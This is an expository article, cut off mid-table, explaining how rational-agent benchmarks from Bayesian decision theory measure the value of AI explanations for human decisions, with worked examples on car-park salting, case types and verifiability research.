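# Measuring AI explanations against an ideal Bayesian decision-maker

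## Decision problems, signals and the ideal Bayesian decision-maker

People increasingly see the output of a machine-learning model before they make a decision. For example, a radiologist may read a risk score next to an X-ray, and a moderator may read a model's prediction of whether a review is genuine. The output rarely shows how the model arrived at its prediction, so researchers in explainable AI have developed methods that add an explanation. The explanation may highlight the words or pixels that most influenced the prediction, show a similar past case, or give reasons in text. A common argument for these methods is that explanations help people tell which predictions to follow and which to overrule, and so make better decisions.

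Researchers can evaluate that argument with rational-agent benchmarks. They define the decision as a formal problem, compute the average score an ideal decision-maker would earn with the same information as the study's participants, and compare it with the participants' average score. The ideal decision-maker is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from how common each outcome is and revises that belief by the rules of probability as it receives information. The approach belongs to statistical decision theory, and researchers used it in experiments on charts before applying it to AI explanations.

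### What experiments on explanations have found

Much of the interest in these benchmarks comes from a run of disappointing experiments. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers, covering January 2020 to June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions or outcome measures, which gave 370 effect sizes. People with AI help did better than people without it, by 0.64 on Hedges' g, a standardised difference between group averages, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was stronger alone (g = −0.23).

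Explanations made no detectable difference to either result. Measured against the stronger of the two, the 142 effect sizes with an explanation averaged −0.25 and the 228 without one averaged −0.21. Measured against people alone, the averages were 0.62 and 0.65. (Later authors have sometimes misread the total. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, describe a meta-analysis of 370 studies, roughly half of them with an explanation. The original counts 370 effect sizes, and 38% of them involve an explanation.)

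A weakness of this comparison is that it pools experiments that differ in task, participants and type of AI. Of the variation among their effect sizes, 97.7% reflects something other than sampling error. Explanations might help with one type of AI and hurt with another, but Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect such interactions.

However, studies that directly compare explained and unexplained predictions point the same way. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment on two real datasets in which AI predictions generally raised people's accuracy, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether explanations raised it further. The paper notes that without a group that saw only the prediction, the whole gain would have been credited to the explanations. Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision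 Support on Human Task Performance*, pooled studies of classification tasks and found that people did better with explained AI support, but that the explanations were not the decisive driver. The measured effect of explanations also varied with the studies' risk of bias.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no meaningful gain in average accuracy from language model explanations of varying persuasiveness. The explanations made people rely on the AI more, but reliance on its wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on its right ones, and in some cases more. People also took longer to answer.

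Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to put less effort into explanations and more into other questions, such as how to divide work between person and machine. Whether they are right depends on why explanations showed no clear effect on average. The explanations may have contained nothing that could improve the decision, perhaps because the task left little to improve, or they may have contained useful information that people missed or misapplied. A better explanation method could address the first problem but not the second, where training or a different presentation might help. To separate the two, a researcher needs to know how much the information could have improved the decisions.

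### The parts of a decision problem

A decision problem has four parts. The *state* $s$ is a fact about the world that the decision-maker does not know when choosing. The *actions* are the available choices. The *payoff* $u(a,s)$ is the score for taking action $a$ when the state is $s$. The joint probability distribution $\pi(v,s)$ describes how often each state occurs together with each *signal* $v$, which is anything the decision-maker sees before choosing.

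Guo and colleagues give the example of a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. The state is whether the patient has the disease. The physician scores 1 for ordering a biopsy if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, and scores a fixed amount $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 for withholding it in either case. The physician therefore does best to order the biopsy whenever the probability of disease exceeds $\epsilon$. The signal combines the patient's X-ray, the model's risk score and an explanation of that score, and a researcher can ask what each contributes.

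Before seeing any signal, the ideal decision-maker holds a *prior*, which is simply how common each state is:

$$p(s)=\sum_{v}\pi(v,s).$$

After seeing the signal $v$ it holds a *posterior*, which it obtains by Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(s\mid v)=\frac{\pi(v,s)}{\sum_{s'}\pi(v,s')}.$$

Some experiments ask participants for a probability instead of a choice, and these need a payoff that rewards honest reports. A *proper scoring rule* is a payoff for stated probabilities under which reporting one's true belief always maximizes the expected payoff. The standard example is the quadratic rule, which subtracts the squared distance between the reported probability $r$ and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For someone who believes the event has probability $q$, the expected loss is $q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2$, which is smallest at $r=q$. Subtracting the unsquared distance does not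 give a proper scoring rule. The expected loss is then $q(1-r)+(1-q)r$, which is linear in $r$, so someone who believes the event has a 70% chance would do best to report 100%.

Researchers can turn any payoff for actions into a proper scoring rule by choosing the action that is best under a person's reported belief and scoring the report by that action's payoff. This puts choices and stated beliefs on the same scale.

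### Baseline, benchmark and the value of information

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, define three quantities from these parts. The *rational baseline* is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who knows only the prior. With no signal to distinguish one case from another, this agent takes the same action every time:

$$R_\varnothing=\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}\,[u(a,s)].$$

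The *rational benchmark* is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the signal, forms the posterior and takes the best action under it, averaged over all the signals that might arrive:

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi(\cdot\mid v)}\,[u(a,s)]\Big].$$

The *value of information* is $\Delta=R_V-R_\varnothing$. The two formulas differ only in the order of averaging and maximising. The baseline agent averages over all cases and then picks the best single action, while the benchmark agent picks the best action for each signal and then averages. $\Delta$ is never negative, because an agent with a signal can ignore it. It is zero when the same action is best for every signal.

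### A worked example: salting a car park

Wu and colleagues illustrate the definitions with an imaginary experiment on weather forecasts. Participants see a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and decide whether to salt a car park. They lose 100 points if they leave it unsalted and it freezes, 10 if they salt it and it does not freeze, and none otherwise. The forecast is always a bell curve centred on 5°C, with a standard deviation of 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, each equally likely. A wider curve has more of its area below zero.

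| Standard deviation of forecast | Probability of freezing | Expected payoff, no salt | Expected payoff, salt | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.62% | −0.62 | −9.94 | no salt |
| 3°C | 4.78% | −4.78 | −9.52 | no salt |
| 4°C | 10.56% | −10.56 | −8.94 | salt |
| 5°C | 15.87% | −15.87 | −8.41 | salt |

Someone who knows only the prior puts the probability of freezing at 7.96%, the average of the four probabilities. Never salting then loses 7.96 points on average and always salting loses about 9.20, so the rational baseline is −7.96. Someone who can read the spread off the chart salts only in the last two rows. Their expected scores in the four rows are −0.62, −4.78, −8.94 and −8.41, which average to a rational benchmark of about −5.69. The information in the forecast is therefore worth about 2.27 points per decision.

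The best action changes where the two expected losses are equal. With a freezing probability of $p$, leaving the ground bare loses $100p$ points on average and salting loses $10(1-p)$, so the threshold is $p=1/11$, or about 9.1%. Wu and colleagues round this to 0.1. None of the four forecasts falls between the two numbers, so the rounding doesn't change the results. It does make the scoring rule slightly improper, because someone who believes the chance of freezing is 9.5% would do slightly better to report 20%. Salting would lose 9.05 points on average, and leaving the ground bare would lose 9.5.

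The imaginary experiment compares several charts. One shows an interval around the expected temperature, another shades the range of temperatures by probability, and a third animates a series of possible outcomes. All three show the spread, so they have the same benchmark of −5.69, and any difference in how well participants did with them would come from how people read charts. A fourth chart shows only the expected temperature. Since that is 5°C every night, the chart never changes, so participants could not learn from it when to salt, and its benchmark equals the baseline.

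When real participants make these decisions, their average payoff is the *behavioral score*, and the benchmark minus that score is the *behavioral loss*. A participant who salted only on the widest forecast would score about −6.09 and capture roughly 82% of the available 2.27 points. A participant who salted every night would score −9.20, below the baseline. This second participant may have read the chart perfectly but feared ice, or may never have looked at the chart, and we cannot tell which from the score alone. For such cases, Wu and colleagues use a calibrated score, which measures the information about the state in participants' answers, even when those answers score badly.

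The baseline is harder to beat than random guessing. Flipping a coin each night would score about −8.58, and a person could beat that by never salting, without looking at the forecast. Only a score above the baseline of −7.96 is evidence that participants got useful information from the chart.

Researchers can run these calculations before recruiting anyone. If the imaginary experiment paid one dollar per decision, plus or minus a cent for each point, an ideal participant would expect 92.0 cents without the chart and 94.3 cents with it, an increase of 2.5%. A participant who worked this out could reasonably decide that the chart was not worth looking at, so researchers would learn little about it from a null result.

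### Why the benchmark is a ceiling

Wu and colleagues do not intend the "rational agent" framework as a theory of how people decide. It sets an upper limit on expected payoff that holds whether or not people are Bayesian. A person who sees the signal $v$ and nothing else that bears on the state may choose by careful reasoning, habit or whim. Any such method amounts to taking each action with some probability given $v$, so the person's expected payoff is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of the available actions. This average cannot exceed the largest of those payoffs, which is what the ideal decision-maker gets. Averaging over all signals gives $R_V$ as the upper limit, and psychology affects only how far below it people fall.

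The limit is usually lower than a perfect score. In the salting problem, someone who could foresee the weather would score 0, but the limit is −5.69 because the forecast leaves uncertainty that no reader could remove. Judging participants against perfect accuracy would penalize them for that uncertainty.

This limit assumes that the person sees nothing beyond the signal. That is true in the salting experiment because the researcher draws the night's temperature at random from the forecast probabilities. A physician who can look at the patient may know things that the recorded data leave out, and could then beat a benchmark computed from those data. The limit also applies to expected payoffs, so a lucky participant can exceed it over a few trials. To compute it, the researcher must know the joint distribution of signals and states, which is easy when the researcher invented the distribution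 but hard when the signals are photographs or paragraphs, because it must then be estimated from limited data.

The ideal decision-maker knows the prior, meaning how common each state is, but many experiments never tell participants. Part of the behavioral loss may then come from not knowing the prior rather than from misreading the chart or the explanation. Jessica Hullman, one of the paper's authors, acknowledges this problem in a blog post, *A rational agent framework for improving visualization experiments*. Wu and colleagues argue that participants who receive feedback over many trials can roughly learn the prior. This is plausible for long experiments with feedback, but it doesn't apply to short experiments without it. So a large behavioral loss shows that the information could have supported better decisions, but it is weaker evidence that participants failed to understand what they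 saw.

Another reader of Hullman's post suggested that much of what the salting task measures is whether people can do the arithmetic of costs and probabilities, and that an experimenter would learn more about a chart by asking directly how likely freezing is. Hullman agreed that a finer-grained question would be better in a real study, but replied that the framework applies to such questions too, since stating a probability is itself an action with a payoff. The reader also noted that without a decision task, there is no way to say how much it matters that someone mistook an uncertainty of two degrees for one degree. A decision task therefore shows how much errors matter in practice, but it also adds a source of error unrelated to the display.

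The method does not apply to some studies. If every participant sees the same data in a single trial, the state never varies and the baseline equals the benchmark. If the question has no correct answer, as when researchers ask how a chart makes people feel, the responses cannot be scored.

### From perception research to charts and explanations

Researchers compared people with an ideal Bayesian agent before the approach was applied to charts. In psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, ideal observer analysis calculates how well such an agent could perform a perceptual task and treats the result as an upper bound on human performance. Researchers use the shortfall to reason about what limits perception. Wu and colleagues present their framework as related to this tradition, with the addition of a baseline. This lower reference point lets a researcher express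 a human score as a fraction of the distance between the baseline and the upper bound.

Data visualization researchers had already begun to compare people's reactions to charts with Bayesian inference. They mostly used those comparisons to find patterns in human judgment and to suggest new designs. Design advice that steers people towards the Bayesian answer may fail if human judgment bears no relation to it, but the ceiling set by the ideal Bayesian decision-maker holds whether or not people reason like one. Wu and colleagues also complained that studies of how charts convey uncertainty seldom set a well-defined decision, and tended to rely on perceptual accuracy or on participants' reports of satisfaction and confidence.

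Wu and colleagues tested the framework on two award-winning experiments, both of which Hullman had co-authored. In one, Fernandes and colleagues asked people to decide when to leave for a bus stop after seeing a prediction of when the bus would arrive. They reported that with a certain dot plot, half of decisions earned more than 95% of the optimal payoff and about 80% earned more than 90%. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who ignored the display and always left at the best fixed time would earn 92.1%, 90.1% and 96.4% of the optimum under the three payoff schemes. Participants could therefore have achieved much of this performance without the chart. The bonus for using the display was also small, about 2% to 7% of what a participant could expect without it.

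The other experiment, by Kale and colleagues, asked people to use charts to decide whether to pay for a new player in a fantasy sports game. The ideal participant would earn $2.17 on average with the charts and $1.66 without them. Wu and colleagues judged this increase of almost a third a reasonable incentive.

The bus study also included a display that showed only the average predicted arrival time, with no uncertainty. This display had the same benchmark as the full distribution, although the equivalent chart was worthless in the salting problem. Each arrival distribution in the experiment had a different average, so an agent who knew the design could work out the whole distribution from the average. The value of a signal therefore depends on the set of cases in which it appears as well as on what it displays. The benchmark also assumes an ideal reader who makes inferences that few bus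 passengers would attempt, so two displays with equal benchmarks may not be equally useful to ordinary people.

Guo and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the visualization paper, applied the definitions to AI explanations. An explanation replaces the chart as a signal, but with a complication that the weather forecast did not have. It comes with the case and the model's prediction, and a computer program generates it from those two things.

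## How much an ideal decision-maker could gain from an explanation

Call the case $X$, the model's prediction $\hat Y$ and the explanation $Z$. Two popular programs for computing $Z$ from the other two are SHAP, which gives each feature of the case a score for its contribution to the prediction, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for slightly altered versions of the case. (These programs also consult the model, but the model is the same for every case, so this makes no difference below.)

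Guo and colleagues asked how far such an explanation could raise the rational benchmark. Their Proposition 1 is that it cannot raise it at all for someone who already sees the case and the prediction:

$$R_{X\cup\hat Y\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat Y}\quad\text{whenever } Z=\mathcal{E}(X,\hat Y).$$

### Why a computed explanation adds nothing

The proof needs only Bayes' rule. An ideal decision-maker who has seen the case $x$ and the prediction $\hat y$, and then sees the explanation $z$, holds the belief

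$$\pi(s\mid x,\hat y,z)=\frac{\pi(s\mid x,\hat y)\,\Pr(z\mid x,\hat y,s)}{\sum_{s'}\pi(s'\mid x,\hat y)\,\Pr(z\mid x,\hat y,s')}.$$

The program always produces the same explanation for a given case and prediction, whatever the true state, so $\Pr(z\mid x,\hat y,s)$ equals 1 for every state. The denominator then sums to 1, and the formula reduces to $\pi(s\mid x,\hat y)$, the belief the agent held before seeing the explanation. Because its belief is unchanged, the agent takes the same action and has the same expected payoff.

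An ideal decision-maker who wanted the explanation could generate it by running the program. The proof also works for programs that involve chance, such as those that test random variations on the case, as long as the randomness is independent of the state.

Guo and colleagues use a different argument, based on a theorem David Blackwell published in 1953. One signal is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing anything more about the state. By Blackwell's theorem, an ideal decision-maker never does better with the garbling than with the original, whatever the payoff. Anyone who has the case and the prediction can produce the explanation by running the program, and anyone who has all three can discard the explanation. The signals with and without the explanation are therefore garblings of each other, so an ideal decision-maker does equally well with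 either.

The same argument applies to the prediction. The model computes it from the case, so an ideal decision-maker who sees the whole case gains nothing from the prediction either, and $R_{X\cup\hat Y}=R_X$. This decision-maker already knows how cases and states are related, which the model tries to learn from its training data. People do not know this, and in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, they did better with AI help than without it. So Proposition 1 does not prove that explanations are useless to people, since the same reasoning would make predictions useless to them too.

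If participants see the full case, their ceiling is $R_X$ with or without the explanation, so an explanation can raise their score only by reducing their behavioral loss, which is the gap between that ceiling and their score. It might, for example, make it easier to work out how likely each state is, or to judge whether the prediction is right. Anyone who proposes such an explanation method as a decision aid is therefore claiming that people use the case imperfectly without it, in some way that the explanation corrects. Guo and colleagues want researchers to state that claim when they propose the method, as a model of how people will use the explanation.

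### When the proof does not apply

The proof assumes that the person sees all the information the program used to compute the explanation. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's full credit history, but the loan officer sees only a summary. An explanation that mentions three missed payments omitted from the summary gives the officer a new fact and can raise the ceiling.

This condition depends on what information is displayed, not on whether people can interpret it. A layperson looking at an X-ray can see the model's whole input but cannot read it. The benchmark for that person still includes everything an ideal reader could get from the image. A heatmap of the areas that raised the risk score therefore counts as redundant, and the layperson's inability to read the image counts as behavioral loss.

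An explanation can also draw on outside data. A program that quotes an earlier blood test from the patient's record adds information about that patient if the physician has not seen the test. A program that shows a similar past case from a fixed archive adds no information about the patient, because it picks the same case whenever it gets the same X-ray. An ideal decision-maker who knows how often that X-ray goes with disease learns nothing from the past case, but a real physician, who does not know that frequency, might learn a good deal.

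The proof does not cover a report on the model's track record, such as that it has been right 70% of the time on similar cases, because nobody could work this out from one case and one prediction. However, the benchmark assumes the agent knows the joint distribution of predictions and states, and so already knows the track record. The report raises the ceiling on the agent's performance only if the researcher treats the model's reliability as uncertain, for instance because participants see several models of different quality. It can still help people who don't already know the track record. In her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often leave measures of uncertainty out of explainable AI, since these can give direct information about the state.

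People might also hope an explanation will teach them how the model works. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, studied someone who knows only the broad class of functions the model belongs to. The prediction for one case rules out every function that would have predicted something else, and the explanation rules out every function that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions form a less complex set, measured by how well the set can fit random noise.

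They proved that several popular explanations fail this test when the model could be complex. If the model could be any differentiable function, neither its slope at one point (a gradient explanation) nor a case that would have got a different prediction (a counterfactual explanation) is informative. Very roughly, a function that can bend freely may have the stated slope at one point and do almost anything elsewhere. SHAP scores fail in the same way if the model could be any decision tree. These explanations become informative if the user also knows that the model is simple or changes slowly. Gradients also become informative if they are guaranteed to hold in a region around the case.

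These theorems give reason to doubt that people will learn a complex model from explanations of single predictions. They do not rule out that an explanation helps someone understand the case in front of them, because Günther and colleagues measure knowledge of the model, not the quality of decisions.

### The different values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define several quantities for researchers to calculate. The *theoretic value* of an explanation is the value of information of the full case:

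$$\Delta_{\mathcal E}=R_X-R_\varnothing.$$

The formula does not include the explanation. An explanation that the program computes from the case can at most help people use the case, so the value of the information in the case limits how much they can gain from the explanation. Every such explanation for a given task has the same theoretic value, as would random highlighting or a blank box.

In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman grants that this is surprising at first. She describes the upper limit as a property of the task and considers it useful for that reason. As in the car-park example, a researcher can check before a study whether the information is valuable enough to make the task a good test. The limit also does not depend on which explanation method the researcher favours.

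This makes the theoretic value a good way to choose tasks, but it cannot be used to rank two explanations. Its name is also misleading, because the value comes from the case, not the explanation. Guo and colleagues also define two quantities that depend on the explanation. The *independent value*, $R_Z-R_\varnothing$, is what an ideal decision-maker gains from seeing the explanation alone. The *contextual value*, $R_{\hat Y\cup Z}-R_{\hat Y}$, is what the explanation adds for an ideal decision-maker who sees the prediction but not the case. These two values need not add up to the theoretic value. Both matter most when participants cannot see the case, or in effect ignore it.

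The *human-complementary value* takes account of what people can already do without help. If $H$ stands for people's own unaided decisions, it is

$$R_{H\cup X}-R_H.$$

The ideal decision-maker first uses people's decisions as a signal, then also sees the case. The difference in score shows how much of the useful information in the case is missing from people's decisions. An earlier version of the paper illustrates this with home price estimates, scored by average error as a percentage of the selling price. Three features of each home were worth 24.2% to an ideal decision-maker who otherwise knew only the overall distribution of prices, but only 9% to one who also had people's estimates, so those estimates already contained much of the same information.

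*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise defines the value of a signal as how much it would help someone who used it optimally. It makes a similar point about AI assistance in general, that what usually matters is the joint value of the AI's and the human's signals, not the value of the AI's signal alone. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) used an experiment on house prices to test whether a related quantity could identify the AI model that helps people most.

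To calculate the human-complementary value, Guo and colleagues assume that people's decisions eventually reveal all the information they have. This is a strong assumption for yes-or-no answers, because someone who is 55% sure and someone who is 95% sure may both answer yes.

People's decisions can also contain information that the recorded case lacks. If people saw only $X$, their decisions are a garbling of $X$, so adding them to $X$ cannot raise the benchmark. If $R_{H\cup X}$ is higher than $R_X$, people must have information beyond $X$, and $R_X$ is not an upper bound on their performance.

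The *behavioral value* is how much the explanation changes people's average payoff, which a randomized experiment can estimate. Unlike the other quantities, it can be negative, because an explanation can mislead people. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation score below the rational baseline. An explanation with a low theoretic value may therefore still help, by stopping people from doing worse than they would if they ignored the cases.

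Hullman recommends checking the theoretic value first, then the human-complementary value, and running an experiment only if both are high.

### A worked example with four types of case

Suppose cases come in four equally common types, which differ in how often the state is 1. The decision-maker guesses the state and scores 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, so the average payoff is accuracy. The model predicts state 1 for the first three types and state 0 for the fourth. Two explanations are available, and each labels the case red or blue.

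| Type of case | Chance of state 1 | Model's prediction | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | red | red |
| 2 | 70% | 1 | blue | red |
| 3 | 30% | 1 | red | blue |
| 4 | 10% | 0 | blue | blue |

Someone who knows only the prior can be right at most 50% of the time, because state 1 is as common as state 0. Someone who sees only the prediction should follow it. When the model predicts 1, the state is 1 in 63.3% of cases (the average of 90%, 70% and 30%), and when it predicts 0, the state is 0 in 90% of cases. Since the model predicts 1 three times as often as 0, following it is right 70% of the time.

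Explanation A changes the ideal decision-maker's beliefs but not its guesses. When the model predicts 1, a red label lowers the chance of state 1 from 63.3% to 60%, and a blue label raises it to 70%. Both are above one half, so the best guess is still 1. With explanation B, a blue label on a prediction of 1 occurs only in type 3 cases, where the chance of state 1 is 30%. The ideal decision-maker then overrules the model, which raises the decision-maker's accuracy to 80%.

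| What the decision-maker sees | Best guesses for types 1 to 4 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prior | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 50% |
| Explanation A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 60% |
| Explanation B | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 80% |
| Prediction | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 70% |
| Prediction and explanation A | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 70% |
| Prediction and explanation B | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 80% |
| Full case | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 80% |

Both explanations have a theoretic value of 30 percentage points, the difference between the full case and the baseline. A has an independent value of 10 points and a contextual value of zero, while B has an independent value of 30 points and a contextual value of 10. As A shows, an explanation can carry information about the state and still add nothing to the prediction.

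Suppose an experiment has three groups, none of which can see which type a case belongs to. One group sees only the prediction, one also sees A, and one also sees B. All three groups score 66%, which is what people would score if they followed the model in 90% of cases and went against it in a random 10%. Someone using a conventional analysis would conclude that neither explanation helped.

The ceiling was 70% both for participants who saw A and for those who saw only the prediction, and both groups fell 4 points short. Explanation A added no useful information to the prediction, so training people to read it could not have made it useful. Participants who saw B had a ceiling of 80% and fell 14 points short. They did not use the useful information B gave them, which is a reason to try a clearer display or some practice before giving up on B.

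The diagnosis would change again if participants could see the type of each case. The ceiling would then be 80% and the loss 14 points in all three groups. By Proposition 1, neither explanation would add any information, and the results would show that neither helped people make better use of the case.

A 14-point loss could occur even if people read the labels correctly, because they may have been solving a different problem from the one the benchmark describes. Hullman points out that researchers often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then analyse the results with another.

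The example also shows a limitation of the human-complementary value. Suppose unaided people can see the type but interpret it backwards, guessing 0 for types 1 and 2, and 1 for types 3 and 4. They score 20%. An ideal decision-maker who saw only their answers would reverse them and score 80%, which is as good as seeing the full case. The human-complementary value is therefore zero, and researchers following Hullman's procedure would not test an explanation on these people, although one that corrected their mistake could raise their accuracy by 60 points. A low value means the case adds little information for an ideal decision-maker who interprets people's answers correctly, but people may still be using their own information badly.

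All of these values depend on the payoff. In the biopsy decision, not acting scores 0.65 points, so acting is better only if the chance of state 1 is above 65%. Someone who sees only the prediction never finds a chance that high, so they never act and always score 0.65. With explanation A, they can pick out type 2 cases, where the chance is 70%, and their best possible average score rises to 0.6625. Explanation A is worthless for accuracy, but it adds a small gain of 0.0125 points here.

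Researchers often do not know which payoff is right, so Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the theoretic value for every threshold at which someone might switch from one action to the other, and reporting the lowest result. If the thresholds run from 0 to 1, the lowest result is always zero, because at a threshold of 0 the best choice is to act whatever the information. So the calculation is only useful over a range of thresholds that people might plausibly have.

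### Whether explanations must let people check the advice

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a different account of why explanations so often fail. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can produce *complementary performance*, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone, only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation.

The main example is a maze. The AI advises whether there is a way out and draws a path as its explanation. Tracing a path is quicker than finding one, so the person can accept the advice when the path works and search the maze only when it does not. The team can then do better than either member alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. The check can only confirm that there is a way out, because a drawn path that runs through a wall does not show that the maze has no exit.

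Most explanations in the experiments offered no such check. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects but ends in disappointment. The model predicts a positive review and highlights the words of praise. The highlights look reasonable, but the prediction is wrong. An explanation can also look wrong when the prediction is right, and a person who rejects the explanation then has to solve the problem from scratch.

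To support their claim, Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tasks from earlier papers. They judge that explanations allowed verification in five of these, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that the team beat both of its members. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not. In the remaining three it did, but people did as well with only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. All of these results fit the claim, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allow verification, and some of those decisions are debatable. For questions about long documents, they count written reasons as verifiable in a study where people could interact with the AI, but not in one where a debate had a single turn. Someone who knew the results could unintentionally sort borderline cases to match them.

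The maze also illustrates Proposition 1. The AI computes the path from a maze that the person can see in full, so an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from the path. People benefit because tracing a path takes less effort than finding one. Guo and colleagues agree with Fok and Weld on this example.

Researchers disagree about whether explanations that people cannot check can help them. Guo and colleagues call an explanation verifiable if it directly contains information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is right. They accept that someone who knows nothing about the task needs this information, because such a person cannot otherwise judge the prediction or the explanation. But they argue that someone with partial knowledge can benefit without it, by comparing the features the explanation highlights with their own sense of what matters.

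This reply misses part of the original claim. Fok and Weld's best example of a verifiable explanation is a path drawn on a maze, which contains no information about the state beyond what is already in the maze. They also treat verification as a matter of degree and allow that an explanation can reveal a gross error, as when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. And they don't deny that other explanations can improve people's decisions. If the AI is better than the person, an explanation that only makes the person trust the AI more will raise accuracy. They argue that the team will then do no better than the AI alone.

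When there are two options, a person who overrules the AI corrects an error if the prediction was wrong and introduces one if it was right. The team therefore beats the AI alone only if people overrule more wrong predictions than right ones. To do that, they need some ability to tell them apart, which could come from their own knowledge rather than from the explanation.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received an AI's overall advice, and some also saw the advice broken down by type of input, a written explanation, or both. Researchers counted how often people followed right advice or overruled wrong advice. That share rose from 61.8% with the overall advice alone to 63.9% with an explanation and 66.9% with both the explanation and the breakdown. People with more information followed the advice more often but were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Participants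 overruled right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so someone who always followed the AI would have scored 11.1 points higher on this measure than participants did on average, and higher than any of the four groups. Explanations can therefore improve people's decisions without helping them check the advice, as Guo and colleagues maintain, and the result still falls short of complementary performance, as Fok and Weld would expect.

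Fok and Weld question this way of measuring reliance. If two loan applicants have identical files and the AI gives the same advice on both, but one defaults and the other repays, following the advice counts as appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other, though nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would rather call reliance appropriate when the AI can be *expected* to do better than the person, which is closer to how an ideal decision-maker would choose.

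The four types of case also test Fok and Weld's claim, because nobody can establish that a prediction is right. Even for type 1, the model is wrong a tenth of the time. Yet someone who sees the prediction and explanation B can reach 80%, compared with 70% for the model alone and 50% for a person who knows only the prior. This is complementary performance without verification in the ordinary sense. Fok and Weld could answer that the blue label allows partial verification, since it lowers to 30% the chance that a prediction of 1 is right. But if every change in that probability counts as verification, the claim is true almost by definition and no experiment could count against it. The claim is substantive only if it is about how much effort a person needs to check an answer.

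Research on sources and evidence fits the claim about effort, but it has another possible explanation. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a preregistered experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from a language model. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were cited. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who checked facts with an AI's help overwhelmingly rated the underlying evidence as the most useful thing they saw, whether or not they also saw an explanation. However, what people found useful may differ from what made them more accurate.

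Sources may help people by making an answer easier to check, or by giving them facts they did not have, which would raise the best performance an ideal decision-maker could reach. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving every participant the whole source document and highlighting the relevant passage for only half of them. An ideal decision-maker would do equally well in either group, so any difference between the groups would come from how easily people used the document.

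Fok and Weld suggested a test with the same property in 2023. People see a maze with three exits and must say which is nearest, and the AI recommends one. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to the recommended exit will not produce complementary performance, because people would still have to work out the other two distances, but that drawing the shortest paths to all three exits will. Neither drawing would help an ideal decision-maker, who could work out all three distances from the maze itself.

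## Recalibrating people's answers and dividing their losses

The same behavioral loss can have different causes. In the example with four types of case, the people who fell short with explanation B may not have looked at the label, or they may have noticed it and misjudged what blue meant. A clearer display could help with the first problem, while the second might require practice with feedback.

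Raw scores do not separate these problems, because a person can take in the information and still score badly. Someone who can tell risky cases from safe ones may state the risks on the wrong scale, such as saying 8% where 13% is correct. Someone else may have the right probability in mind but choose the wrong action. Answers like these can still carry information about the state, so a reader who knew what they meant could decide well. Wu and colleagues measure how well such a reader could do.

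### The calibrated score

Suppose a researcher collects all the trials on which participants gave the answer $r$, which may be an action or a stated probability, and counts how often each state occurred. These frequencies, $\pi^B(s\mid r)$, show what the answer turned out to predict. An ideal decision-maker who saw only the answer would adopt them as its belief and take the best action under that belief. The *calibrated score* is its average payoff over all the answers:

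$$R_B=\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi^B(\cdot\mid r)}\,[u(a,s)]\Big].$$

This is the formula for the rational benchmark with participants' answers in place of the signal. The calibrated score is never below the rational baseline, because the ideal decision-maker can ignore the answers. It is never below the participants' own score $B$ either, because the ideal decision-maker can take whatever action each answer implies. If participants saw nothing but the signal, their answers are a garbling of it, so the calibrated score cannot exceed the benchmark. The behavioral loss therefore splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

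$$R_V-B=\underbrace{(R_V-R_B)}_{\text{extraction loss}}+\underbrace{(R_B-B)}_{\text{use loss}}.$$

The *extraction loss* is the value of the information that never reached the participants' answers. The *use loss* is the value lost when participants reported or acted badly on information that did reach their answers. Wu and colleagues call these belief loss and optimization loss, and divide both by the value of information $\Delta$ to compare experiments with different payoffs. The extraction loss is at most 100% of $\Delta$, but the use loss can be larger because people can score below the baseline.

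### Four people salting a car park

In the salting problem, the forecast has a standard deviation of 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, and salting is the better choice when the chance of freezing exceeds 9.1%. Suppose four participants state a chance of freezing for each forecast and salt when it is above that threshold.

| Participant | Stated chance of freezing, from the safest forecast to the riskiest | Raw score | Calibrated score | Extraction loss | Use loss |
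|---|---|---|---|---|---|
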